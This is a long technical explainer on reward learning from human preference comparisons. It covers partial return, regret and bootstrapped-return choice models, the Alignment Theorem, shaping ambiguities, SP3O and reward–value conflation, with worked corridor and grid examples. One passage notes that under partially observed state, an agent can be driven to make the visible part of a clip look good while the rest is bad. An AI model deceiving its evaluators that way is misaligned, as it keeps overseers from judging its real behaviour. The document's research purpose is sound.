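Comparisons of single-step clips can also fail to determine which path is better, even without noise. Suppose a walker can finish at once for a reward of −4, or take a two-step detour to the finish. The comparisons might show only that each step of the detour has a higher reward than finishing at once. The detour is better if each of its steps has a reward of −1, but worse if each has a reward of −3.

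Even with noise, a program can't infer the discount factor from one-step clips under partial return, because γ only affects later steps. It could learn that one reward is ten times another without learning whether the person would wait 50 steps for the larger one. The bootstrapped return has the same problem, since the program can offset any change in γ by rescaling V. Regret can help because V\* and Q\* both depend on γ.

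Knox and colleagues note that the best-known work on training language models from human comparisons uses one-step segments, treating the whole response as one action. If the task ends after the response, no future value remains, and two responses to the same prompt share a start state, so all three models predict the same choices. The models can differ in longer conversations, where a response also affects what happens next.

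### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues recruited participants online to find out which model describes people best. Participants practised steering a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid, with rewards shown as dollar amounts. Reaching the destination added 50 and hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and either ended the task. Each move subtracted 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips, mostly three steps long.

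Of the 143 participants, Knox and colleagues excluded 58 for poor scores on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The remaining 50 made 1,812 comparisons.

The researchers gave each model the true rewards, fitted a scale factor, and measured how well it predicted choices it had not been fitted to. Their measure, cross-entropy loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's answer. An answer of "same" counts as half a choice for each clip.

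| Model | Loss | Approximate typical probability given to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |

Regret predicted the choices better, but both models left much of the variation unexplained. Christiano and colleagues had assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, but adding a fitted rate of random answers didn't improve either model. Knox and colleagues also looked at groups of pairs with the same difference in partial return. In the two groups with enough data, people tended to favour the clip in which the van's situation improved more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

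The researchers then hid the true rewards and learned them from the comparisons. They counted a learned reward as successful if the resulting policy got more than 90% of the way from random driving to the best possible driving. With about 180 or more comparisons, both models always succeeded, although the regret model usually gave slightly higher returns. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model succeeded more often.

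Partial return did this well only because Knox and colleagues had collected extra data to help it. Without the pairs that had clips finishing early, its score fell to −12.7, on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is the best possible, while the regret model scored 0.999. Those pairs are what prevent a constant from being added to every reward, so this failure matches the theory.

In a separate test on 100 simulated delivery maps, each model learned from choices generated by its own formula. With 30 comparisons, the regret model succeeded on 83 maps and the partial-return model on 73. With 3,000 comparisons, the regret model succeeded on 96 and the partial-return model on 91. The regret model did less well learning from partial-return choices than the partial-return model did learning from regret choices. The regret model may therefore be more sensitive to people who don't follow it.

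### Teaching people to follow a model

A designer can also try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways to do this in the delivery task. They taught all participants the same rewards and tried to change only how participants used them to compare clips.

In one experiment, the researchers displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use it. This is impractical outside a study, because the researcher would already need to know the reward. In another, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the scores and gave them practice with feedback. The simplest method changed only the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?",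 and to encourage regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table compares each group with a control group. The third column shows whether the intended model predicted the group's choices better, and the last column shows whether that model then learned a reward that more often led to near-optimal behaviour.

| Method and intended model | People (group/control) | Shift in choices | Better learned reward |
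|---|---|---|---|
| Display partial return | 39/42 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| Display regret | 43/42 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| Train on partial return | 10/10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | No |
| Train on regret | 10/10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| Train on partial return, then switch task | 10/10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| Train on regret, then switch task | 10/10 | No | Yes |
| Ask about immediate outcomes | 9/9 | Small, p < 0.05 | Yes |
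| Ask about decision-making | 9/9 | Small, not significant | Yes |

Showing people a score or training them brought their choices close to the intended model, while rewording the question had a relatively small effect. Training people on partial return made their choices more consistent with that model but led to worse learned rewards, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the model's identifiability problems.

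In the task-switching experiment, people trained on the delivery grid and then compared clips of a spaceship in a game with different rewards. Those trained to use regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the method. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired them. Even so, regret predicted the untrained control group's choices better than partial return predicted the choices of the group trained to use it. People seem to judge clips roughly by regret without instruction, which leaves less room for training to help.

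Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also varied the question in a version of the delivery task with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge a clip by its rewards and where the van ended up, including any luck. The choices moved only slightly towards that score but significantly towards regret, which the question wasn't meant to encourage.

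These results need some caution. In the training and question experiments, each group's 450 or 500 comparisons came from only nine or ten people, and the significance tests compared individual answers. The researchers also excluded different numbers of people from each group after comprehension checks, such as 1 of 11 from the regret group and 9 of 19 from each of the others in the first training experiment. Training may have helped people understand the task, not just the score, although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue from their full results that better knowledge of the rewards doesn't explain the shifts.

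### When the person is wrong about the environment

Both sets of experiments taught people the rules and excluded those who misunderstood them. Marklund and Van Roy consider what happens when a person's beliefs are wrong. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid quickly. One clip shows a single step that ends at the left edge, and the other shows two steps that end nearer the treasure. Partial return always favours the single step because it incurs a smaller penalty. But someone who understands the grid may prefer the longer clip, while someone who wrongly thinks that leaving the left edge leads to the right side will prefer the shorter one.

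The person who believes the corridor wraps around makes a similar mistake. They value cells 0 to 3 at 9, 7.1, 7.1 and 9, but a walker who steps left from cell 0 hits a wall.

Suppose the program uses the regret model, accounts for the wall, and assumes that the person knows about it. The person considers stepping left from cell 0 the best possible move, so it has zero regret. In the real corridor, this move means staying in cell 0, so the program has to find a reward that makes staying there optimal. As the previous section showed, raising the reward for stepping against the wall from −1 to 0.9 makes the person's values correct for the real corridor. This change also reproduces the regret of every other move, so no further comparisons could expose the mistake. An agent trained on this reward would push against the wall forever, and its true return from cell 0 would be −10 instead of 3.85.

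The bootstrapped return avoids this because the program learns V from the choices instead of calculating it from the reward. Consider two one-step clips that end in cell 0, one starting in cell 1 and the other in cell 0 with a step against the wall. The person scores both at −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, so they choose each clip half the time. If stepping against the wall earned 0.9, that clip would score 9 and the person would pick it 87% of the time. From the even split, the program can infer that both steps earn the same reward and that the value of being in cell 0 belongs in V.

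The program can then discard the person's V, keep the reward, and calculate new values using the real corridor. The resulting agent walks right from every cell. Marklund and Van Roy prove a general version of this result, which they call the Alignment Theorem.

Marklund and Van Roy's model assumes that a person's beliefs stay fixed while watching the clips. But someone who sees the walker hit the wall may realize that the corridor doesn't wrap around. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to people who are uncertain about the environment and learn from the clips.

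### What happens when the program assumes the wrong model

Marklund and Van Roy also work out what a program would learn from unlimited comparisons if it assumed each model in turn. "Yes" in the table means the learned reward matches the person's preferences. When people choose by regret, "yes" means only that the reward ranks policies correctly in the real environment, which the program is assumed to know.

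| How the person chooses | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

If people choose by partial return, a program that assumes the bootstrapped return can set V to zero everywhere and recover the right reward, but a program that assumes regret can go wrong. Marklund and Van Roy give an example with a good state and a bad state. Staying in the good state gives a slightly negative reward, moving from it to the bad state gives a reward of 0, and every action in the bad state gives a reward of -1. Someone who judges single steps by partial return slightly prefers moving over staying. The program that assumes regret treats this preference as evidence that moving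 is the better decision, so its agent leaves the good state.

If people choose by regret and have correct beliefs, all three programs succeed. Programs that assume partial return or bootstrapped return learn each action's negated regret as if it were the reward, but the negated regret still ranks policies correctly in the same environment.

All three programs fail if people choose by regret and have mistaken beliefs. In the corridor, the person assigns zero regret to stepping against the wall because of where they expect it to lead. The regret program infers a reward of 0.9 for that step, as before. The other two programs infer a reward of 0 for it and negative rewards for every move the person considers a mistake. Their agents also stay at the wall, because stepping right from cell 0 carries a penalty of 3.61. Adding V doesn't help because the person's false belief affects how they judge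 the step itself. The bootstrapped return can separate what people want from what they believe only if they judge the steps in a clip by what actually happened and use their beliefs only for what comes afterwards.

If people choose by bootstrapped return, a reward fitted under the partial-return model can depend on which pairs the researcher shows. Suppose action a earns 0 and ends in a state the person values at 1, while action b earns 0.5 and ends in a state they value at −1. Without discounting, the segments score 1 and −0.5, so the person picks the first about 82% of the time. If this pair appears often enough, the fitted reward will be higher for a than for b, even when the person's values are correct. Fitting under the regret model can also fail, because a person whose values are all zero chooses by partial return, which brings back the problem with the good and bad states.

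The bootstrapped return therefore works in every case where either alternative does. But this result assumes unlimited data, and a more flexible model usually needs more comparisons.

### Human evidence and the case for regret

Some human evidence supports the bootstrapped return, but it comes from people who understood the task. Knox and colleagues tested a version with optimal values, which they called expected return. When they learned rewards from the delivery comparisons, the regret model matched or outperformed expected return at every dataset size. Marklund and Van Roy's experiments used simulated people.

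Knox and colleagues also fitted a model that gives separate weights to the value of the first state, the partial return and the value of the last state. The table shows the fitted weights, scaled so that partial return has a weight of 1.

| Model | First state | Partial return | Last state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
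| Fitted to people's choices | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

The fitted model's loss was 0.548, compared with 0.573 for regret. People gave the last state nearly as much weight as the rewards in the clip, which is strong evidence against partial return. They gave the first state about half the weight that regret predicts, which is almost exactly halfway between the predictions of regret and bootstrapped return.

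In a training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught the regret group to add a clip's partial return to the value of its last state and subtract the value of its first state. The clips in each pair started in the same state, so this amounted to ranking them by bootstrapped return with optimal values. The ten people in this group learned to do it fairly well, but they already knew the task's rewards and rules.

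Supporters of the regret model can cite the first-state weight as evidence that people give credit for improving a bad situation, which the bootstrapped return leaves out. Marklund and Van Roy accept that a designer could add a term for the first state, which would make their model more general but add another quantity to learn. A researcher can also avoid the issue by comparing only clips that start in the same state.

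Supporters of regret can also argue that when people understand the task well, the program only has to learn the reward, because the optimal values follow from it. But the program has to recalculate or approximate those values every time its reward estimate changes, and Knox and colleagues found this slower than learning with partial return.

Mistaken beliefs are harder for the regret model to handle. A program given a person's belief that the corridor wraps around could use it to calculate regret and recover the correct reward of −1 for stepping against the wall. But this requires first finding out what each person believes, whereas the bootstrapped return needs only V, which summarizes how those beliefs affect the person's expectations.

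Whether this advantage matters depends on how people with false beliefs judge the clips. A researcher could teach some participants that the corridor wraps around, then ask them to compare a step against the wall in cell 0 with a step from cell 3 to the prize. Someone who judges decisions by regret would consider both moves perfect and have no preference. Someone who uses the bootstrapped return would score the clips at 7.1 and 9, and pick the step to the prize about 87% of the time.

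## Fitting the reward and the terminal value to comparisons

A program that models a person's choices with the bootstrapped return has to learn both the reward r and the terminal value V from the same set of answers. Including V keeps the person's beliefs about the future out of r. How well this works depends on which pairs of clips the person compares.

### The procedure

Marklund and Van Roy fit both functions together:

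1. Show a person many pairs of clips and record which clip they choose in each pair.
2. Calculate both scores from a reward model and a value model, starting with arbitrary parameters.
3. Turn the scores into a probability with the logistic rule, and adjust the parameters of both models to reduce the cross-entropy loss.
4. Keep r and set V aside.

The loss over all pairs is

−Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

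where p is the predicted probability that the person chooses the first clip, and y is 1 if they chose it and 0 if they didn't. In a small environment, each model can be a table, with |S||A| rewards and |S| values to fit. In a larger one, a neural network can output both.

Programs usually reduce the loss by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose every reward and value in the five-cell corridor starts at zero, so p is 0.5 for any pair, and a person chooses the clip 1, 2, 3 over the clip 1, 0, 1. With a learning rate of 1, the first update raises the reward for stepping right from cell 1 by 0.5, the reward for stepping right from cell 2 by 0.45, and the value of cell 3 by 0.405. It lowers the corresponding rewards and value for the other clip by the same amounts. The update raises both the rewards and the value of the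 chosen clip because a single choice doesn't show which was responsible. To separate them, the program needs other comparisons, such as between clips that reach the same cell by different steps.

After the fit, the agent calculates its own values from r and the best available model of the environment.

### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy's main result gives conditions under which step 4 is safe. They distinguish a person's preferences between clips, which a researcher can observe, from the person's preferences between lotteries over endless trajectories, which the agent should follow. Nobody can watch an endless trajectory, so the researcher has to infer the second set of preferences from the first. Two axioms connect them:

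- **Reward representation.** Some reward function ranks the lotteries correctly by expected discounted return in the limit as γ approaches 1. This means that the person ranks lotteries by their long-run average reward and uses finite gains and losses to break ties.
- **Alignment.** The person has one imagined future in mind, consisting of a policy and a set of transition probabilities. They prefer clip A to clip B exactly when they would prefer A followed by this future to B followed by this future. In the long run, the imagined future must visit each state equally often wherever it starts.

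According to the Alignment Theorem, some pair (r, V) ranks all clips correctly by undiscounted bootstrapped return, and in any such pair, r also ranks the lotteries correctly. This holds even if the person's imagined future is completely wrong about the environment, as long as they apply the same one to every clip.

For the first part, we start with a reward that ranks the lotteries correctly and write g for its average per step in the imagined future. By the second axiom, g is the same after every clip, so the score takes the form that the section on discounting gives for γ close to 1. Here r is the reward at each step minus g, and V is the expected sum of r over later steps.

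The second part has to show that no other reward fits the same choices. We compare only clips that end in one particular state, so that V cancels. Two rewards that rank these clips identically must agree on the best and worst single steps, so we can rescale both to give the best step 1 and the worst step 0. If they disagreed about some other step, one might give it 0.6 and the other 0.4. The first reward would then rank a long clip that repeats this step above an equally long clip made up half of best steps and half of worst steps, while the second would rank it below, which contradicts the assumption of identical rankings. The rewards can therefore differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant, neither of which affects the ranking of endless trajectories.

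The proof allows any sequence of states and actions as a clip, including impossible ones. In the corridor, for example, a clip that repeats "step right from cell 1" is impossible because the walker would have to return to cell 1 after every step. If only possible clips are compared, more of the reward can remain undetermined.

The condition on the imagined future also excludes some ordinary beliefs. Suppose a person thinks that a robot will stay in a pit forever if it falls in, and will otherwise keep earning rewards. They would rank every clip that ends in the pit below every clip that doesn't, however long the clips are, and no finite V can produce that ranking. Discounting by a known γ below 1 removes this problem by making every value finite. The argument about mixtures still works if γ is at least 0.5, because some sequence of best and worst steps can then approximate any discounted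 total between the two extremes.

The theorem also assumes that rewards depend on states the person can observe. If part of the state is hidden, an agent can have an incentive to make the visible part of a clip look good while the rest is bad. Marklund and Van Roy cite 2024 work by Leon Lang and colleagues on this problem. More generally, the method relies on clips that show outcomes as well as actions. Inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, uses only a person's own actions, which don't necessarily reveal whether the person got what they wanted.

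### A repair for people who ignore the future

Someone who judges clips by partial return violates the second axiom, even though their choices reveal their reward well. Marklund and Van Roy give an example with two states and one action. State 1 gives a reward of 1, state 2 gives −1, and V is zero in both.

If a person compares a clip that moves from state 1 to state 2 with an empty clip that only shows state 1, they choose the first, because it scores 1 and the second scores 0. But no future they imagine after the clips can justify this choice, because both trajectories collect the reward in state 1, and the first then makes the worst possible move, while the second might still make a better one.

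To fix this, the researcher adds a fictitious third state and second action, both with zero reward. The imagined future always takes this action and stays in the third state, so nothing after a clip matters. The axiom then holds, and the theorem applies to the enlarged environment. The researcher can then ignore the added state and action, because r still correctly ranks lotteries over the original states and actions.

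### Two simulated people on a grid

Marklund and Van Roy tested the procedure on a 5 × 5 grid with two simulated people. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, and assigned a reward of 1 to that cell and 0 to all others. Both expected the robot to get one move closer on 90% of steps and to stay put on the rest. The second person also believed the grid wrapped around.

The values in this experiment measure how much reward the robot loses before it reaches the goal. A cell that is d moves from the goal has a value of −d/0.9. The bottom left corner is eight moves from the goal, so the first person values it at −8.9. The second person thinks the corner is two moves from the goal and values it at −2.2. Both value the centre at −4.4. If neither clip contains the goal, and one ends in the centre and the other in the bottom left corner, the first person chooses the clip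 that ends in the centre about 99% of the time, and the second chooses the clip that ends in the corner about 90% of the time.

Each clip contained three states from a random walk. To make learning harder, the researchers removed all pairs that ended in the same cell. They then rescaled the learned rewards to run from 0 to 1 and measured the root mean squared error, which fell to 0.1 after about 15,000 comparisons. The program recovered the same reward from both people, despite their different beliefs.

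Learning slowed significantly when the researchers multiplied the first person's values by 2, 4 or 8. This is probably because large differences in V make the choices almost certain, and such choices contain little information about the rewards. The information that one answer gives about a score difference is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the scores are equal, 0.20 when they differ by 1, and 0.0003 when they differ by 8. When both clips in a pair ended in the same cell, V cancelled and learning was faster, especially for the larger values.

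The experiment shows that the fit works when people follow the model exactly, but real people may not. It also used 15,000 comparisons, which is a lot for a grid with 25 rewards and 25 values, and about eight times as many as Knox and colleagues collected in their delivery experiment. A neural network that generalizes between similar states might need fewer comparisons per state, but the grid experiment used tables, so it didn't test this.

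### What the comparisons leave open

Unlimited comparisons of possible clips can still fail to separate r from V. Suppose the reward for a step may depend on the next state s′ as well as on s and the action. Choose any function Φ of states, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step, and subtract Φ from V. The additions to the rewards in a two-step clip are

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] = γ²Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_0)

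The change in the terminal value contributes −γ²Φ(s_2), so the clip's score changes only by −Φ(s_0). The same cancellation happens for clips of any length.

This change to the reward is the potential-based shaping described in the section on discounting. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit it to Andrew Ng and colleagues, who proved in 1999 that it preserves the optimal policies in every environment. A reward that depends only on the state and action doesn't avoid the ambiguity in a deterministic environment, because the state and action determine the next state. But in the grid experiment, the reward depended only on the current cell, and each cell has several possible next cells, so Φ can't vary across the grid.

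**Pairs with the same start.** If both clips in every pair start in the same state, Φ(s_0) cancels and the program can't determine Φ. It could set Φ equal to the person's V, which would make the learned V zero. For the person who believes the corridor wraps around, the learned reward would then be −1.9 for stepping against the wall in cell 0, −3.61 for stepping right from cell 0, −1.71 for stepping right from cell 1, and 0 for each of the last two steps to the prize.

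An agent that plans far enough ahead still chooses correctly with these rewards. From cell 0, walking to the prize is worth −5.15 and staying at the wall is worth −19. Both figures are 9 below the true returns of 3.85 and −10, so the ranking is correct. But an agent that looks only one step ahead from cell 1 would go left for a reward of 0 instead of right for −1.71. The shaped reward contains the person's mistaken values, which cancel only if the agent plans over a long horizon and uses the same γ. A designer who inspects the learned reward could also mistake these values for things the person wants.

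When people compare clips from different start states, Φ must have the same value in all of those states, or the predicted choices would change. A constant Φ has no effect on the rewards when γ = 1, but when γ is below 1 it shifts them so that every trajectory's return changes by the same amount, provided that V is zero after the task ends.

The designer has to impose that last condition, because no clip starts after the end of the task. Otherwise, the program could learn a reward of 0 for the step into cell 4 and a value of 10 for cell 4. The score would still be correct, since 0.9 × 10 = 9, but the learned reward would not include the prize if the designer used it without V.

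Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for people who judge complete trajectories by their return. With logistic noise, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every step the agent can reach, up to shaping with a Φ that is the same at all initial states. If people judge all possible fragments by partial return, the comparisons determine the reward of every possible step exactly, because a step can be compared with an empty clip, which scores zero. With a terminal value, an empty clip showing state s scores V(s). If γ = 1, the researcher can still isolate a step's reward by comparing the step with an empty clip showing the state where the step ends.

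The same algebra makes one finding from the previous section less worrying. Knox and colleagues found that the value of the first state had a weight of about −0.5 in people's choices, whereas it has no weight in the bootstrapped return. If people subtract a fraction w of V(s_0) from the score, a program that uses the bootstrapped return can still fit their choices by setting Φ = wV. It then learns a shaped reward, which ranks policies correctly even if V reflects false beliefs. As before, this works only if people judge the steps in the clip by what actually happened.

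If every clip has only one step, the score is r + γV(s′). The program can add γΦ(s′) to the reward and subtract Φ from V without changing any score, even when clips start in different states. The added reward is not shaping, because it lacks the −Φ(s) term that would cancel it at the next step, so it can change the best policy.

The previous section used two one-step clips that end in cell 0 to rule out a special reward for stepping against the wall. Those clips don't rule out an equal reward for every step into cell 0. If the program attributes all of V to the reward, the person who believes in the wraparound appears to get a reward of 7.1 from each step into cell 0. An agent with this reward would expect a return of 71 from staying in cell 0 forever, so it would never leave.

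A comparison with a longer clip shows whether every step into cell 0 earns 7.1. Suppose the person compares a single step from cell 1 to cell 0 with a clip that makes the same step and then hits the wall. The true scores are 7.1 and 5.39, so they choose the shorter clip about 85% of the time. If every step into cell 0 earned 7.1, the longer clip would score 13.49 and they would almost always choose that one instead.

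*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyzes a program that fits a reward to comparisons of one-step clips, scoring each clip by partial return without V. In the paper's model, rewards belong to states, and a clip's score includes the reward of the state where the step ends. The paper proves that if both clips in each pair start in the same state, the best-fitting reward is the person's V plus a constant.

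Their theorem requires a chain of links between every two states, where two states are linked if some pair contains a step to each of them from the same start. In the corridor, steps from cell 2 lead only to odd cells, and steps from cells 1 and 3 lead only to even ones. Only the pair that starts in cell 0, where one step hits the wall, links an even cell with an odd one. Without that pair, the program could add a constant to the reward of all the odd cells without changing any prediction.

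Comparing two-step clips with each other usually separates r from V much better than comparing one-step clips, although a constant added to every reward still cancels, as the previous section noted. The comparisons can also fail to determine the size of a prize for finishing. In the corridor, subtracting 25 from the value of cells 0 to 3 and 22.5 from the reward for stepping into cell 4 lowers the score of every two-step clip by 20.25, whether or not it ends at the prize, so no prediction changes. But the step into cell 4 now has a reward of −13.5, which is worse than the total of −10 for walking around forever, so the agent avoids the prize. A clip that finishes after one step would reveal the error, because its score falls by 22.5 instead of 20.25.

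These ambiguities are part of a wider problem. Skalse and Abate describe a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann about programs that learn a reward and a model of a person's behaviour together from the same data. If such a program favours explanations that are simple overall, some of its possible solutions are degenerate and explain the data without capturing the person's preferences. The bootstrapped return avoids the general form of this problem by fixing in advance how r and V affect choices. How reliably r and V can be separated therefore depends on whether that assumption is correct and how varied the clips are.

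### Choosing which pairs to show

The derivations above lead to some practical advice for a designer who wants to learn r and discard V:

- **Vary the length.** Use some clips with several steps, and include clips in which the task finishes early. Clips of different lengths separate a reward that the agent collects at every step from a value that the person counts once, at the end.
- **Vary the start states across pairs and within some of them.** Pairs with the same start are still useful, because they avoid the question of how much weight people give to the first state. If all pairs are of this kind, the designer should treat the learned reward as shaped and keep the agent's γ equal to the one used in the fit.
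- **Let many pairs end in the same state after the same number of steps.** V then cancels, so each answer depends only on the rewards. But if both clips end by stepping into cell 4, both collect the prize at the same time, and the choice contains no information about its size. Some pairs should therefore include only one clip that reaches the prize.
- **Avoid pairs with an obvious answer.** Once the program has a rough estimate of r and V, it can look for pairs whose scores are close, since these answers are the most informative.
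- **Show the steps the agent will face later.** As Skalse and colleagues' results imply, comparisons leave the reward unconstrained for transitions that no clip can contain. If the designer later removes a wall, the learned reward for walking through the gap is a guess.

A simulator can easily generate clips that end in a chosen state. With a real robot, the researcher may have to search recordings for clips that end in similar states, and V will then cancel only approximately. The theory gives little guidance on how many pairs of each kind to collect, because it assumes unlimited data.

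### Training a policy without a reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and use comparisons to train a policy directly. Many of them require people to compare complete trajectories, which is laborious when the trajectories are long. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) uses short clips instead and adds a discounted terminal value to the choice model. This value is the expected return from the clip's last action onwards if the policy that produced the clip keeps choosing the actions, plus an error of at most ν. Assmus and colleagues argue that this is more realistic than the regret model, because people only have to extrapolate the behaviour they are watching and don't need to know the best policy.

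SP3O shows each pair to several evaluators and converts their answers into an estimated score difference by inverting the logistic rule. If 40 out of 50 choose the first clip, the estimate is ln(40/10), or about 1.39. SP3O then makes the actions in the first clip more likely and those in the second less likely, in proportion to this difference. As in PPO, it limits how much one update can change the policy.

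Assmus and colleagues prove that, with exact terminal values, improving the expected score of short clips moves the policy in the same direction as improving its full return. The two changes differ only in size, by a factor of 1 − γ^L, where L is the number of actions in a clip. The proof requires that the current policy produced the clips and that their start states follow a particular discounted distribution. In the robot experiments, Assmus and colleagues sampled start states uniformly instead.

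They also derive a limit on the error in estimating a policy's average score when the clips contain N steps in total and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no more than

(1/(1 − γ)) · √(L ln(2/δ)/N) + γ^(L−1) ν

Longer clips give less weight to people's errors about the future, which reduces the second term. But N steps divide into fewer long clips, which increases the first term. The table gives the limit for γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and ν = 10.

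| Actions per clip | Limit with 100,000 steps | Limit with 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| 50 | 10.4 | 7.5 |
| 150 | 9.7 | 4.6 |
| 300 | 11.0 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 19.2 | 6.1 |

Of these lengths, 150 is best for the smaller budget and 300 for the larger one. The formula leaves out the noise in people's answers, so it is a better guide to the direction of the trade-off than to the best length.

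Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O on three simulated robots, an ant, a running "half-cheetah" and a swimmer, with clips of 5, 20 or 50 steps. They compared it with Online DPO, P3O and ZPG, which use complete trajectories and no reward model. In the longest version of each task, SP3O with at least one clip length earned more reward per step than all three. As the tasks got longer, its performance improved for the ant and the swimmer and stayed level for the half-cheetah. In a separate test on the half-cheetah with clips of 5 to 40 steps, the best clip length rose with the number of steps shown, as the formula predicts.

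These comparisons favour SP3O in two ways. First, the researchers used simulated judges, and for SP3O the terminal value was the discounted reward that the robot actually earned after the clip, so each answer contained accurate information about later steps. Second, the researchers equalized the number of steps shown but not the number of answers. In a 1,000-step task, five-step clips give 9,000 pairs per update, compared with 45 pairs of complete trajectories for Online DPO and P3O. At the simulation's 50 answers per pair, SP3O receives 450,000 answers per update instead of 2,250. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O needs feedback throughout training and suggest using rules or AI systems to provide it.

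They also trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, to produce less toxic text. SP3O compared individual sentences, while Online DPO and P3O compared complete continuations. An automatic toxicity classifier chose the preferred text in each comparison. For a given amount of change to the model, SP3O reduced toxicity more than Online DPO and about as much as P3O. When the continuations grew from 64 to 256 tokens, SP3O reached low toxicity in fewer training steps, while the other two methods slowed down. The classifier rated each sentence without estimating what would follow, so this experiment supports using short clips but doesn't test the terminal value.

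SP3O never learns r and V separately, so the designer can't set the person's beliefs aside afterwards. Longer clips are the main protection against false beliefs. Suppose the person who believes in the wraparound compares walking left from cell 1 with walking right, and expects the walker to make the best moves after the clip ends. With one-step clips, the person chooses left about 85% of the time, and SP3O makes the wrong step more likely. With two-step clips, the walker going left hits the wall once, and the scores are equal. With three-step clips, the walker going left hits the wall twice while the walker going right reaches the prize, and the person chooses right about 82% of the time.

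## Keeping estimated value out of the reward

A person with accurate beliefs can still mislead a program that learns from their comparisons. This happens if they choose clips partly for the reward they expect later, but the program models their choices with a partial return that has no terminal value. The program can then fit those choices only by raising the rewards of steps that lead to good states, so the learned reward r includes the value of those states.

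Suppose someone who understands the five-cell corridor compares one-step clips. They score the step from cell 3 to the prize at 9, a step back from cell 3 to cell 2 at −1 + 0.9 × 7.1 = 5.39, and a step from cell 2 to cell 3 at −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. If the program uses these scores as rewards, its agent can take the prize for a return of 9, or walk back and forth between cells 3 and 2 forever, earning 5.39 and 7.1 in turn, for a discounted return of about 62 with γ = 0.9. The agent therefore never takes the prize, and its true return is −10.

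The scores are accurate, and an agent that took the highest-scoring step from each cell would go straight to the prize. But adding the scores up counts the same prize again at every step, because each score already includes the expected future reward.

### The degree of conflation

Marklund and colleagues call this mixing of reward and value conflation. They consider an agent that maximizes its average reward per step, with rewards that belong to states. V\*(s) is the total amount by which the rewards after state s exceed or fall short of the long-run average under the best policy. A learned or handwritten reward r̂, which they call a proxy, conflates r and V\* if

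c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V\*

for some positive number c, some constant k and some β above 0 and up to 1. The degree of conflation is β. At β = 1 the proxy is the value function, and as β approaches 0 it approaches the true reward. The numbers c and k are there because rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change which policy has the higher average. The definition assumes that r and V\* don't already rank policies identically for this reason.

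Marklund and colleagues use a small example to show that even a little conflation of reward with estimated value can produce the worst possible behaviour. Such conflation may seem harmless or even useful because it rewards the agent for reaching states that a person considers promising.

### Three states

The agent can be in one of three states: a common state with reward 0, an intermediate state with reward −1 or a goal state with reward M. In each state it can move or stay. Moving from the common state succeeds with probability ε, and otherwise the agent remains there. Moving from the intermediate state always leads to the goal. From the goal, the agent returns to the common state whatever it does.

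Let M = 20 and ε = 1/100. An agent that always moves spends 100 steps on average in the common state, then one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, the best possible average. An agent that goes to the intermediate state and stays there averages −1 per step, the worst possible.

Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of 1 at the intermediate state. Always moving then yields a proxy reward of 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the intermediate state yields 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there, and its true average reward is −1 per step.

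To find the β of this proxy, we need V\*. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the intermediate state is worth 18.63 and the goal 19.81. The intermediate state has a high value because the goal is one step away, even though being there carries a penalty of 1. Solving for β gives about 0.10. The table shows the average reward per step of three policies under proxies with different degrees of conflation.

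| Policy | True reward | β = 0.05 | Proxy paying 1 (β ≈ 0.10) | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | −0.02 | 1 | 18.63 |
| Always move | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

No other policy can beat the best of these three, because the average reward depends only on the share of time spent in each state, and every achievable set of shares is a mixture of theirs. The agent's choice switches at β ≈ 0.061. When M is large and ε is small, the threshold is roughly β = 1/M + ε, so a smaller β can switch the choice as the prize grows and becomes harder to reach. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, the choice switches at a β of just over 0.002.

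The agent can collect the large reward at most once every 102 steps on average, so even a reward of 20 adds only about 0.2 to its average reward per step. But a small error at a state where the agent can stay forever counts at every step.

### The three theorems

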